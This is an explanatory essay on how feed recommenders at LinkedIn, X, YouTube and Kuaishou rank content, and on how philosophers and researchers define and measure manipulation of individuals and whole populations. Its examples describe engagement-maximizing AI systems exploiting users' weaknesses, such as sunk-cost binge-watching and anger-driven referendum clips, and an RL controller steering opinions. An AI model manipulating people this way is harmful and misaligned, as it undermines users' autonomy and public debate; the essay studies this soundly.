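# Manipulation of whole populations through recommender systems: definitions and measurement

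## How recommender systems choose content and how users change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Instagram, YouTube, X and LinkedIn use these systems to fill their feeds, and online shops and music services use them too. By July 2026 Instagram had 2 billion daily users and Facebook more than 2 billion, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Software, rather than staff, chooses what each person sees many times a day, and these choices can change what people do, believe and want. Researchers disagree about when such influence on a whole population amounts to manipulation and how to measure it.

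### One post on its way through a feed

LinkedIn's engineers have published a fairly full account of how their feed works, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). It describes the model that now ranks most of the feed traffic on a network of 1.2 billion members. In an invented example, a manager writes three paragraphs on LinkedIn arguing that remote work has made her team worse. That evening Mara, who has never heard of the manager, opens the app.

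LinkedIn cannot run its ranking model on every post each time somebody opens the app, so it first collects candidates from several sources, including posts by Mara's connections and posts by strangers that look relevant to her. About 500 of them typically go on to the ranking model. The largest platforms discard a larger share. In an engineering article on its retrieval software, Meta (2026) describes narrowing millions of reels and photos to thousands in under 100 milliseconds, by finding items whose numerical descriptions are close to the user's and removing any that are in the wrong language or violate policy. If the manager's post is dropped at this stage, no later stage can restore it.

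The ranking model then estimates how Mara would respond to each candidate. Its main input is a history of up to 1,000 posts that LinkedIn has shown her and what she did in response to each. It outputs a probability for each action that LinkedIn wants to predict, including a "long dwell", meaning that she stays on the post past a set time, and a "contribution", meaning a like, comment or share. These estimates also depend partly on how other people have already reacted to the post. Hertel and colleagues found that signals of a post's general popularity improved the prediction of long dwells by 2.5 percent on a standard accuracy measure.

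Next the platform boils the probabilities down to one number. X released the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, as the trade site PPC Land (2026) reported, and the description that X (2026) attached to a later version gives a formula that fits LinkedIn's account as well:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user takes action i, and wᵢ is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. X's model predicts fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The description gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes, which can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose Mara has a 10 percent chance of liking a post by an old friend and a 1 percent chance of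 replying to it, and the corresponding chances for the manager's post are 4 and 3 percent. If a like and a reply each count 1, the friend's post scores 0.11 and the manager's 0.07. If a reply counts 10 instead, the friend's post scores 0.20 and the manager's 0.34, so the manager's post goes to the top.

The system ranks items by score, subject to some final rules. X, for instance, lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that no one author fills the feed.

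Mara sees the manager's post near the top, reads to the end and writes an irritated reply. LinkedIn logs that it showed her the post, that she stayed, and that she commented. If she had scrolled past, the event would probably not have entered the training data, because LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the showings that drew no click. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day on new interactions, so tomorrow's predictions about Mara will reflect a reply she wrote because today's ranking showed her the post. Highly active members dominate the training data, though Hertel and colleagues have seen no sign so far that less frequent members get worse rankings as a result.

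Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, have entered this pipeline at several points. In the lightest use, labelling, a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram, and Meta can pass its analysis of topic and tone to the ranking systems. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger role at YouTube, where a language model adapted to the company's data produces candidates directly. Each video has a short code derived from its content, and the model generates the codes of videos that the user may want next, much as a chatbot generates the next word. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a single generative model for both retrieval and ranking, which handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps at the time of the *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025). LinkedIn had less success when it prompted a language model,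 in plain text, to predict whether a member would click on a post. The model was expensive to run, handled the strength of ties between members poorly, and never beat the existing ranker in live tests.

The objectives of recommender systems have changed much less than their methods. YouTube's model learns from the videos users clicked, with each click weighted by a hand-designed reward. Kuaishou reports gains of 0.54 and 1.24 percent in the time people spend in its two apps. Its engineers also concede that nobody has a clear definition of a "good" recommendation, and they count hundreds of competing goals inside the company. A system trained to maximize total engagement over many future visits, rather than only the next one, may also learn to change its users.

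### What a click is evidence of

Engagement is the recorded behaviour that these systems predict and reward, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Companies use it because it is plentiful and available immediately, without questionnaires. They also treat it as a sign of what people want. Meta, for example, called reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching" when it reported a ranking improvement for Reels.

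That is an inference, and Mara's reply shows where it can go wrong. Her behaviour is what LinkedIn recorded, a long dwell and a comment. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that remote teams get less done. Her mood is irritation, which may soon pass. A preference is what she would choose or value, as distinct from the behaviour a platform records, such as whether she would rather have such quarrels in her feed or whether she would rather work at home. The post could have changed any one of these without changing the others. It might persuade her that remote teams get less done without making her want to go back to the office, or it might only make her angry.

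Behaviour depends on all of these, and also on what is on offer. Mara can click only on what the feed shows her, and she is more likely to click on something near the top. She may also click because a headline misled her or her thumb slipped. Clicks are still evidence of what people like, because people generally click more on things they like. Accidental clicks average out over a thousand posts, but errors that are all in the same direction do not. If irritation reliably draws replies from Mara, a longer record of her replies will only provide stronger evidence that irritation draws replies.

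While training their model, LinkedIn's engineers also found that when a member spent more than 15 seconds on the first post of a visit, the member was more likely to spend a long time on the other posts of that visit than on posts from other visits. They treated this as a technical problem, because the model could exploit the pattern in training but not in use, and they removed it by shuffling the posts within each visit. A natural explanation is that dwell time depends on the occasion as well as the post, as when a member waiting for a train lingers over everything.

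Alternatively, platforms can ask people what they want to see, and they have begun to do so. Instagram users can now describe this in their own words on a page called "Your Algo". But people also request things, such as documentaries, because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them, so their requests are also imperfect evidence of their preferences.

The difference between behaviour and preference also matters for whole populations. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on its customers' purchases, starting from the records of 2,191 real Amazon customers. At each purchase, a simulated customer picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses alone from a mix of bestsellers, past purchases and random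 unfamiliar items. As the loop ran, individuals bought a wider range of items, while purchases across the shop concentrated on fewer items. Under some recommenders, customers' purchases also grew more alike. The formula for customers' own choices stays the same throughout, and only its inputs change, such as each item's popularity. Someone who saw only the sales could easily conclude that tastes had converged, although the simulation does not model changes in taste separately.

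### How tastes change anyway

Real people's preferences change, and did so long before feeds existed. Exposure alone can change them, as when people come to like a tune or a food more after encountering it several times, which happens often. Practice can also make a chore enjoyable, as with chess. Some apparent changes are discoveries. Someone who tries climbing and loves it may have had the disposition for years without knowing it, and an observer would find this very hard to distinguish from a newly acquired taste.

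Out of habit, a person can keep opening an app every morning after they have stopped enjoying it, and still miss it when it is gone. Friends make a person's tastes more like their own, but people also choose friends who already resemble them, which makes this influence hard to measure. Arguments often change what people want by changing what they believe. For example, Mara may stop wanting meat after reading about how farms operate. People's wants also change as they get older, have children, move or lose their jobs.

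A feed works through many of the same channels, including exposure, habit, argument and friends' opinions. Suppose a researcher establishes that Mara came to enjoy workplace quarrels through repeated exposure. This would not show whether the change is objectionable or whether the feed caused it, since her office alone may have exposed her to plenty of quarrels.

### One user, two feeds

Statisticians handle the question of responsibility with potential outcomes, an idea that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and that Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. A potential outcome is what one would observe of a user under a given action by the platform, whether or not the platform takes that action. Say LinkedIn could give Mara, for six months, either its ranked feed or a chronological one with her connections' posts in order of time. At the end somebody asks her, carefully, how much she wants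 to read about workplace disputes, on a scale from 0 to 10. Write Y(ranked) for the answer she would give after the ranked feed and Y(chronological) for the answer she would give after the other. The effect of the ranked feed on Mara is then

$$Y(\text{ranked}) - Y(\text{chronological})$$

When the outcome is a preference, as here, the name for this difference is an induced preference shift.

Suppose Mara's taste for workplace disputes starts at 3. During those months she also gets a difficult new boss, so her taste would rise to 5 even with the chronological feed. With the ranked feed, it would rise to 7. The choice of feed therefore accounts for only 2 of the 4 points she gains when she uses the ranked feed. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 4 to the feed.

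The measured effect of the ranked feed depends on the baseline it is compared with, which in this example is the chronological feed. If Mara would have ended at 4 without LinkedIn, the ranked feed caused a change of 3 points relative to no platform and 2 points relative to a chronological feed. Both figures are correct, but which one matters for a charge of manipulation is disputed.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for Mara. If she gets the ranked feed, the 5 remains unknown. A platform can estimate the average effect by randomly assigning many users to one of two feeds and comparing the average outcomes, but this doesn't reveal the effect on Mara herself. LinkedIn tested its new ranker this way against its previous one. Two measures of behaviour rose: time spent by 2.10 percent, and the volume of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 percent. The gains were largest among the most active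 members, and there was no significant change among new ones. Because the test compared only the two rankers, it cannot show how either compares with a chronological feed or with no feed.

Some companies also estimate effects for individual users. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a video service that calculates every day how different treatments would affect each user's time in the app and number of videos viewed, then uses the results in ranking. So the industry already has working tools for estimating causal effects, and it applies them mostly to engagement. The same tools could estimate effects on a preference if someone could measure that preference well enough.

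Even if someone did, and the 2 points were certain, it would still be open whether LinkedIn had manipulated Mara. A feed that introduces a person to cello music and leaves them loving it has changed a preference, and few people would complain. If a company designed a feed to exploit lonely users but failed to change them, plenty of people would still object to the attempt. Whether the system caused a change, compared with some stated baseline, is therefore a separate question from whether causing it was manipulative. Experiments help answer the first question, but the second also requires a definition of manipulation, and the definitions conflict even when Mara is the only person concerned.

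## What counts as manipulating one person

Suppose Mara also uses a video app, and it recommends the first part of a sixty-part series about a missing yachtsman. She enjoys it. In other viewers' records, people who finish ten parts rarely give up. The app's ranking model has learned this pattern, so the next part keeps appearing at the top of her feed, and it plays automatically. By part 30 she is bored. But she has already spent ten hours on the series and stopping would feel like wasting them, so she watches the other ten hours too, mostly after midnight on nights when she had meant to sleep. Nobody at the company planned this, and the engineers trained the system only to maximize watch time.

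*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) outlines this case. A recommender that maximizes engagement might do best by drawing users into a long series and relying on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. This looks like manipulation, but the main philosophical accounts disagree about whether it is, and several have difficulty classifying it because nobody intended it.

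### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudges

The app could have kept Mara watching through rational persuasion, deception or coercion, which are all established terms. Telling her, truthfully, that part 34 contains new evidence would have been rational persuasion, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Announcing that the next part was the last when thirty remained would have been deception if somebody at the company had arranged it to mislead her. Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Susser and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both treat it as a special case of manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues add that it does not need a false statement. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane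 can talk about real recent crashes. Locking Mara's photographs until she finished the series would have been coercion, because it would have left her only one acceptable option, though she may still reason well in taking it.

Plenty of influence fits none of these descriptions. A tense trailer for part 31 may give Mara no new reason to watch, and a well-informed smoker learns nothing new from pictures of diseased lungs. Both are non-rational persuasion, but the lung pictures, at least, are not obviously manipulative. So manipulation cannot be defined as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

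Nudges are harder to classify. As Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, a nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving the options open. Autoplay is a nudge, and so is a reminder that it is past midnight. Susser and colleagues think it matters whether a nudge is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects for one. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but think that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though it may be justified. Defenders of nudges reply that choices have to be arranged somehow, and a feed does have to show something next. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), answers that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a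 job out of the door.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

The sunk cost fallacy is a textbook weakness, so Mara's case fits that part of the definition. Whether the influence is hidden depends on what has to be hidden. Mara can see part 31 starting, and she probably knows that the company would like her to keep watching. She doesn't know that the model ranks the series so highly because people at her stage seldom quit. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, complains that the definition doesn't specify whether the hidden thing is the intended outcome, the psychological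 mechanism or the way the software produced the recommendation. The requirement of intention is harder to meet, because the company intended Mara to watch a lot of video but had no plan to exploit her reluctance to waste ten hours.

Some overt influences also look like manipulation. A roach motel is a design that makes a subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel, and the customer usually knows what is going on. Nagging and guilt trips are also hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that most overt guilt trips are failed attempts at covert ones, because people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide. The roach motel is hard to explain this way, because the customer sees the obstacle, allows for it and gives up on cancelling anyway.

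Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. Under that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, so the obvious remedy is to tell users to be more alert. Klenk would rather regulate the people doing the manipulating.

### Bypassed reason, tricks and pressure

Most of the other accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

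If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine, then the app does not manipulate Mara. She deliberates, and "I've come this far" is an argument for watching part 31, though a bad one. A looser definition that covers any non-rational influence would include what the app does to her, but it would also include the cliffhanger at the end of part 1. Even a candidate who dresses up for a job interview would be manipulating the interviewer, since one good suit is poor evidence of what somebody is like at work.

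In a 2025 version, Massimo Renzo drops the idea of bypassing. On his view, manipulators turn a person's ability to respond to reasons against itself. They intentionally interfere with the person's efforts to act on the reasons that person has, so that the person falls short. This fits Mara's case well, because not wanting to waste effort is generally a sensible rule and the app profits when she misapplies it. But Renzo also requires intention, and Noggle's worry about all such accounts is that there are many kinds of reason. Mara has a reason to sleep, but also some reason to find out what happened to the yachtsman.

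On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Mara's state of mind is faulty because she gives weight to ten hours that she cannot get back. Philosophers disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. Some say that the influence must appeal to something the influencer regards as a bad reason. A ranking model does not judge reasons, so on that version it cannot trick her. If the standard is objective, it might, provided that trickery does not require anyone to be trying to trick her.

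Pressure accounts instead concern how unpleasant it is to refuse. A patient who takes a drug because the doctor will otherwise be upset is under pressure, though not coerced. Mara loses very little by closing the video app, so the feed hardly pressures her. It would if the app displayed a streak of thirty consecutive nights that she would lose by going to bed. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so they can accept that the plain feed manipulates her in some other way.

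In a 2025 book, Noggle tried to unite tricks and pressure under a "Mistake Account", on which all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. A trick induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces an akratic choice, one that goes against the chooser's own better judgement. Mara makes both mistakes. She overrates the hours already spent, and at one in the morning she keeps watching although she thinks she should be asleep. Of the accounts so far, this one fits her case best. It fits some cases of pressure less well. A parent who buys a new phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have correctly judged that the quiet is worth the money. Noggle grants that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akratic choice will convince people.

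Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks that people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a machine. The resemblance comes in degrees, and Cohen does not offer necessary and sufficient conditions. It is stronger when the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has unwelcome effects or comes from an intention to operate the person in this way. Mara's feed has most of these features but not the intention, so it would fall somewhere in the middle. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studies emotional manipulation by chatbots, also sorts cases by a list of features without requiring all of them. Such lists handle the variety of real cases better than any single definition, but they don't supply the cut-off needed to count cases of manipulation.

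### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), defines manipulation as influence that pursues a particular goal by means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. On this view, manipulators use whatever works. Manipulation does not require a bad intention, because the goal can be the function of a design rather than anyone's intention. For example, the function of a roach motel is to lock customers in, whatever its designers had in mind.

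Klenk's standard example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which is very close to Mara's case. On this view, the app is plainly manipulating her, because it recommends part 31 to raise watch time, without considering whether she has any good reason to watch it.

But the same is true of part 1, which she enjoyed, and of a cello recital the app might have recommended instead. If a system ranks everything by predicted watch time, everything it recommends would count as manipulation. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk that generative AI could turn out to be necessarily manipulative, and says this result would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

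Klenk suggests comparing the system's actual output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. This test might separate the recital from part 31, but it would miss cases that Klenk wants to include. One example, borrowed from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they happen to win votes. Klenk regards this politician as manipulative, but an honest politician might have given the same speech, so the comparison would find no discrepancy. It is also unclear what a video feed meant to reveal reasons would recommend. Fairly obvious facts bear on a decision about a vote or a loan, but the main reason to watch a series about a yachtsman is that one would enjoy it, and a recommender already estimates something close to that.

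### Incentive and intent in a machine

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how one could measure each and whether a definition should include it, but they don't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to change a user if the change would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the system, the user and the reward, and checking whether any path runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the reward. The right diagram is difficult to draw because beliefs and preferences don't have clear boundaries. An incentive doesn't always lead to manipulation, since a system may have too little data or training to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. A language model may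 pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, and a system with random settings could behave exactly like a skilled manipulator by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

Intent is supposed to separate such flukes from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about consciousness. For a more exact version they turn to Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who define intent in causal terms. Roughly, an agent intends an action *a* if it performs *a*, if it could have done something else, and if

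$$EU(a) \geq EU(a') \quad \text{for every available alternative } a'$$

Here EU is expected utility, the average of the agent's utility function over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is in the agent's own model of the world. Say the app's expected viewing time is 18 minutes if it shows Mara part 31 and 7 minutes if it shows her the recital. If its utility is minutes viewed and these are its only options, it intends to show her part 31.

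That result is correct but not very informative, because the sum would be the same if Mara loved the series. Manipulation depends on whether the system intends a particular effect on her. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has a definition that covers results.

On Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Mara's continued watching may well qualify, since the app predicts it, logs it and earns reward from it. But the app has no record of her feeling that she has put in too much to stop, so it could intend that she keep watching without intending that sunk costs keep her there. Checking either claim requires access to the system's model of the world, which in many systems is only implicit.

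Leaving intent out of a definition also has a drawback, because the definition could then count the app as manipulative even if it had shown Mara the series only once, at random, to see what would happen. That would seem too harsh. But intent to change someone's beliefs isn't enough to make something manipulation. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises is designed to change what students believe, and that doesn't make it manipulative.

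Manipulation may not require full intent, even between people. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that the manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. For companies, this view shifts attention from the algorithm to the engineers. Noggle mentions the option of calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) goes further and suggests attributing intention to an AI system based on its designers, its product's purpose, its users or its foreseeable effects. Once the video company's analysts have noticed that bored viewers finish long series, they can hardly call that effect unforeseeable.

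Researchers who test AI systems have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) limits the term to influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Read literally, this definition would exclude Mara's feed.

### Whether manipulation must be covert

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether an app changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead test how well people understand the system, for example by having them predict what it will do. Nearly every recommender is covert by that standard, including the harmless ones, so covertness cannot be sufficient for manipulation. The same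 problem affects the definition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes to many experts, which is influence in pursuit of a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding.

Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary. They argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Benn and Lazar (2021) disagree in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. They accept that manipulation can work by concealment, as when casinos keep clocks out of sight, but argue that many cognitive weaknesses affect people's choices just as much when people know about them. They count any influence as manipulation if it changes a person's behaviour by undermining that person's power to choose in ways that advance their own goals, for instance by preying on emotions or biases.

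Benn and Lazar seem to be right that manipulation need not be covert. Suppose Mara has read about the sunk cost fallacy, knows exactly why the app keeps offering her the series, and wishes it would stop, yet still watches part 31. She has not assented, but she isn't coerced either, because she could close the app and lose nothing. The argument that manipulation must be covert does not account for her case. How often knowing about a bias fails to protect people is an empirical question. If it usually did protect them, covertness would still be a useful warning sign. Carroll and colleagues favour reducing covertness whether or not it belongs in the definition.

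### Harm

Carroll and colleagues take their measure of harm from Jonathan Richens and co-authors, who say that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This requires choosing a baseline, and the choice is contentious. The series harmed Mara if she would otherwise have slept, but perhaps not if she would have watched something worse on another app.

Harm is not sufficient for manipulation, since honest advice can turn out badly. It is less clear whether harm is necessary. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and one might call this a beneficial manipulation. Noggle imagines someone using a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from returning to an abusive partner. The friend is better off, but another way of protecting them would still have been preferable.

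Susser and colleagues reply that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages the process of deciding and leaves people unable to understand their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test this empirically.

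Benn and Lazar are cautious about harm for a different reason. They doubt that a liberal critic should base an objection on a judgement about which pastimes make a life better, and they don't think addictiveness makes platforms much more manipulative than video games. They think the seriousness of a case depends on how reliably the influence works and how much worse the resulting choice is than the one the person would otherwise have made. For Mara, that means comparing ten hours of lost sleep with whatever she would otherwise have done with those nights.

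## What counts as manipulating a population

Suppose 40 million people use a video app in a country that is about to hold a referendum on a new railway. Nobody at the company that runs the app cares whether the railway is built. But the app's ranking model has learned that people finish angry clips about the railway's cost, so it shows more of them, and support for the railway among users falls by half a percentage point.

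Half a percentage point of 40 million is 200,000 people. If the clips won nobody over to the railway, the average user had a 1 in 200 chance of switching from yes to no. Each switch removes a yes vote and adds a no vote, so if everyone votes, 200,000 switches change the margin by 400,000 votes. That would turn a 300,000-vote win for the railway into a 100,000-vote loss.

This effect is almost impossible to see by looking at any one user. Mara probably did not change her mind. If she did, her vote almost certainly did not change the result, which is why Benn and Lazar think that even a switched vote matters little for the individual voter. The people who lose most may be commuters who have never opened the app. A definition based on how strongly the app steered each user and how much worse off each one ended up could therefore classify all 40 million cases as trivial and leave out the effect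 on the referendum.

Real campaigns have similar success rates. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) describes an experiment in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50 percent more effective than generic ones. Even the matched advertisements led to a purchase less than 1 percent of the time. But the experiment reached more than 3.5 million people, so a rate of only 0.1 percent would mean 3,500 sales.

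### Small chances and large groups

Benn and Lazar call this kind of influence stochastic manipulation, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. It is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour but has a considerable effect on a group. Rain on polling day also fits that description, so their second element matters. They think stochastic manipulation also exploits weaknesses in how groups decide, such as people's failure to coordinate. One result is the tragedy of the commons, in which people each act reasonably for themselves but together ruin something they share. Their example is Amazon's "Prime" badge. Following it may benefit each shopper, but shoppers' combined purchases help to put Amazon's competitors out of business. Similarly, a viewer loses little by watching a gripping clip about the railway, but the public gets a lopsided debate that no single viewer can correct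 by watching less.

Benn and Lazar do not think stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the people it changes. In their view, manipulating someone is wrong partly because it undermines the person's autonomy and partly because it shows disrespect. The damage to autonomy does not depend on how likely the attempt was to work, but an attempt that was unlikely to work shows less disrespect than one that was almost certain to. Suppose a campaigner manipulates Ann by a method that practically always works, and also tries a method with a 1 in 200 chance of success on 200 other people, of whom only Ben succumbs. Benn and Lazar hold that an unlikely attempt that succeeds is not much worse than one that fails. So if Ben were wronged as seriously as Ann, each of the other 199 people would be wronged nearly as seriously too. That is hard to believe, so Ben must have a weaker complaint than Ann.

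The claim that success adds so little is doubtful. Ben changed his vote and the others did not, and by Benn and Lazar's own account his autonomy suffered as much as Ann's. The argument also applies to each attempt separately, but a result that is uncertain for each person can be nearly certain for a group. If the 40 million app users switch independently of one another, the total who switch will almost certainly be within 1,500 of 200,000. Real users influence each other, which makes totals less predictable, but a company that knew these odds could hardly call the result a long shot.

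Benn and Lazar mainly object to concentrated power. Stochastic manipulation lets a few people with the right tools move whole populations towards their own goals, and only the companies know how well their influence works. Benn and Lazar compare this to a water supply that might be turning people into remote-controlled robots, when only one private company can test the water and it does not share the results. Even if the water is fine, people have reason to stop trusting each other, since there is little point in debating with someone who may be under an opponent's control. Widespread belief in manipulation can therefore damage democracy even when the manipulation fails.

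Benn and Lazar deny that many users' separate agreements to the terms of service can make this power legitimate. They also see no easy remedy. Requiring the company to promote accurate information about the railway would increase its power over the debate, and they find giving that power to governments even less attractive.

This is a strong objection to the company's position, but it does not depend on anything the company has done, because a platform that could tip a referendum has that power even if it never uses it. Evidence for the objection would be a measure of what the platform could do, such as its performative power, while a charge of manipulation concerns what it did.

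### Emergent manipulation

Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022), in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, offer a more formal definition, adapted from the account of individual manipulation as careless influence that Klenk gave in *(Online) manipulation* (2021). On their definition, someone sets out to manipulate a group if two conditions hold:

(a) the manipulator uses some tactic to try to get the group to do something, and

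(b) the manipulator does not care whether the tactic shows the group any reason to do it.

These conditions describe an attempt, so a campaign can meet them and fail. Pham and colleagues focus mainly on cases with three further features, which they call emergent manipulation. Emergent manipulation is holistic, meaning that it does not reduce to the manipulation of individuals. It is multiply realisable, because it does not depend on which individuals change. For example, any 200,000 voters would have defeated the railway. It also involves powers that only groups have, such as mobilising a movement or deciding a referendum.

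The railway case clearly has the last two features. Whether it is holistic is less obvious, because a sceptic could describe it as 200,000 small manipulations and a vote count. Pham and colleagues offer a better illustration. They imagine an assembly in which every member is well informed and wants to build a school, but vague rumours about free-riders give each member reason to doubt that the others will contribute, and the school never gets built. If somebody had spread the rumours on purpose, the assembly would have been manipulated even though no member reasoned badly.

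Emergent manipulation can be stochastic, fragmented, or both. Pham and colleagues call a campaign stochastic if it contacts a great many people but is expected to change only a few, which is enough for it to succeed. Such a campaign works better if its message appeals to people who already partly agree. This definition of "stochastic" is narrower than Benn and Lazar's because it refers to what the campaign is trying to do. In fragmented manipulation, a central group with a hidden agenda produces the message, but people receive it from a local source they trust, and it seems to belong to a genuine movement.

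The main example is the 2010 general election in Trinidad and Tobago. A pensioner, Percy Villafana, had stood with his arms crossed and refused to let the prime minister cross his property during a walkabout. The gesture spread on Facebook and became a protest movement called "Do So!". Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy later notorious for its part in the 2016 US election, was working for the opposition United National Congress, whose supporters are mostly Indo-Caribbean. The firm promoted the movement, partly through graffiti that appeared to come from young people, to make them apathetic about voting. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said young Indo-Caribbeans would vote anyway because their parents would tell them to, while young Afro-Caribbeans would stay at home.

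The plan fits both forms of emergent manipulation, but the evidence that it worked comes from Nix's own sales talk. In a recorded presentation, he claimed a difference of about 40 percent in turnout among people aged 18 to 35, which supposedly swung a "very close" election by about 6 percent. He later denied that the firm had ever suppressed votes.

The election was not close. According to the Political Database of the Americas' *2010 Parliamentary Elections*, the opposition coalition won 59.8 percent of the vote and the governing People's National Movement 39.5 percent. Even if 6 percent of voters had switched to the coalition, it would have had a majority without them. A simpler explanation for the landslide is that the opposition had united. In 2007, by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's figures, the two main opposition parties together won about 342,000 votes to the government's 300,000,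 but the votes were split between them. By 2010 they had joined forces, as Global Voices' *Trinidad and Tobago Election Landslide* (2010) recounts. The coalition won about 90,000 more votes than its members had in 2007, while the governing party lost about 14,000. Turnout was 69.45 percent, the highest in more than a decade, according to election commission figures relayed by the blog Jyoti Communication (2010). Some young people may still have stayed at home because of the campaign, since one group's turnout can fall while the total rises. But these totals don't support the claim that the campaign decided the election.

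Pham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how effective such campaigns are. They object mainly to the effect on political legitimacy, which in their view requires trust among citizens as well as individuals who can think for themselves. A young person who stayed at home might, on reflection, stand by that decision, but Pham and colleagues argue that young voters as a group could not, because the campaign reduced their turnout without regard for their interest in voting. But it is not clear that young voters had a common interest. The plan relied on some of them favouring one party and some the other, and low turnout on the other side helped those who supported the coalition. Condition (b) has the same problem, because it refers to a group's reasons, and members of a group often have opposing reasons.

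Pham and colleagues' other example avoids some of this difficulty because the damage is to institutions many citizens rely on. The Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian influence operation, ran fake pages for groups across American politics, from "Blacktivist" to "Stop All Immigrants", and its content reached 126 million people on Facebook. It also spread distrust of the news media. Whether or not the operation changed any particular vote, a government cannot easily justify its policies to the public if people have no news source they trust.

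### A feed with no political aim

The video app plausibly qualifies as stochastic manipulation, even though nobody designed it to stop the railway. Benn and Lazar describe stochastic manipulation in terms of the chance of changing each person and the size of the total effect, and their description does not require anyone to target the electorate. Their objection about power fits less well, because nobody is using the app to get what they want from the referendum, though the company could do so and outsiders would struggle to tell.

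Pham and colleagues require an aim. If the act is voting no, the app does not meet condition (a), because its objective does not refer to votes. By contrast, the model in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) explicitly targets opinions. In it, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, directs agents called propagators, which try to bring a group to a predefined set of opinions. If the act is instead watching videos, the app arguably meets both conditions, since its training rewards more viewing whether or not people have any reason to watch. It would still not be stochastic manipulation in Pham and colleagues' sense, because a stochastic campaign needs to change only a few people, whereas the app gains from every extra minute that anyone watches.

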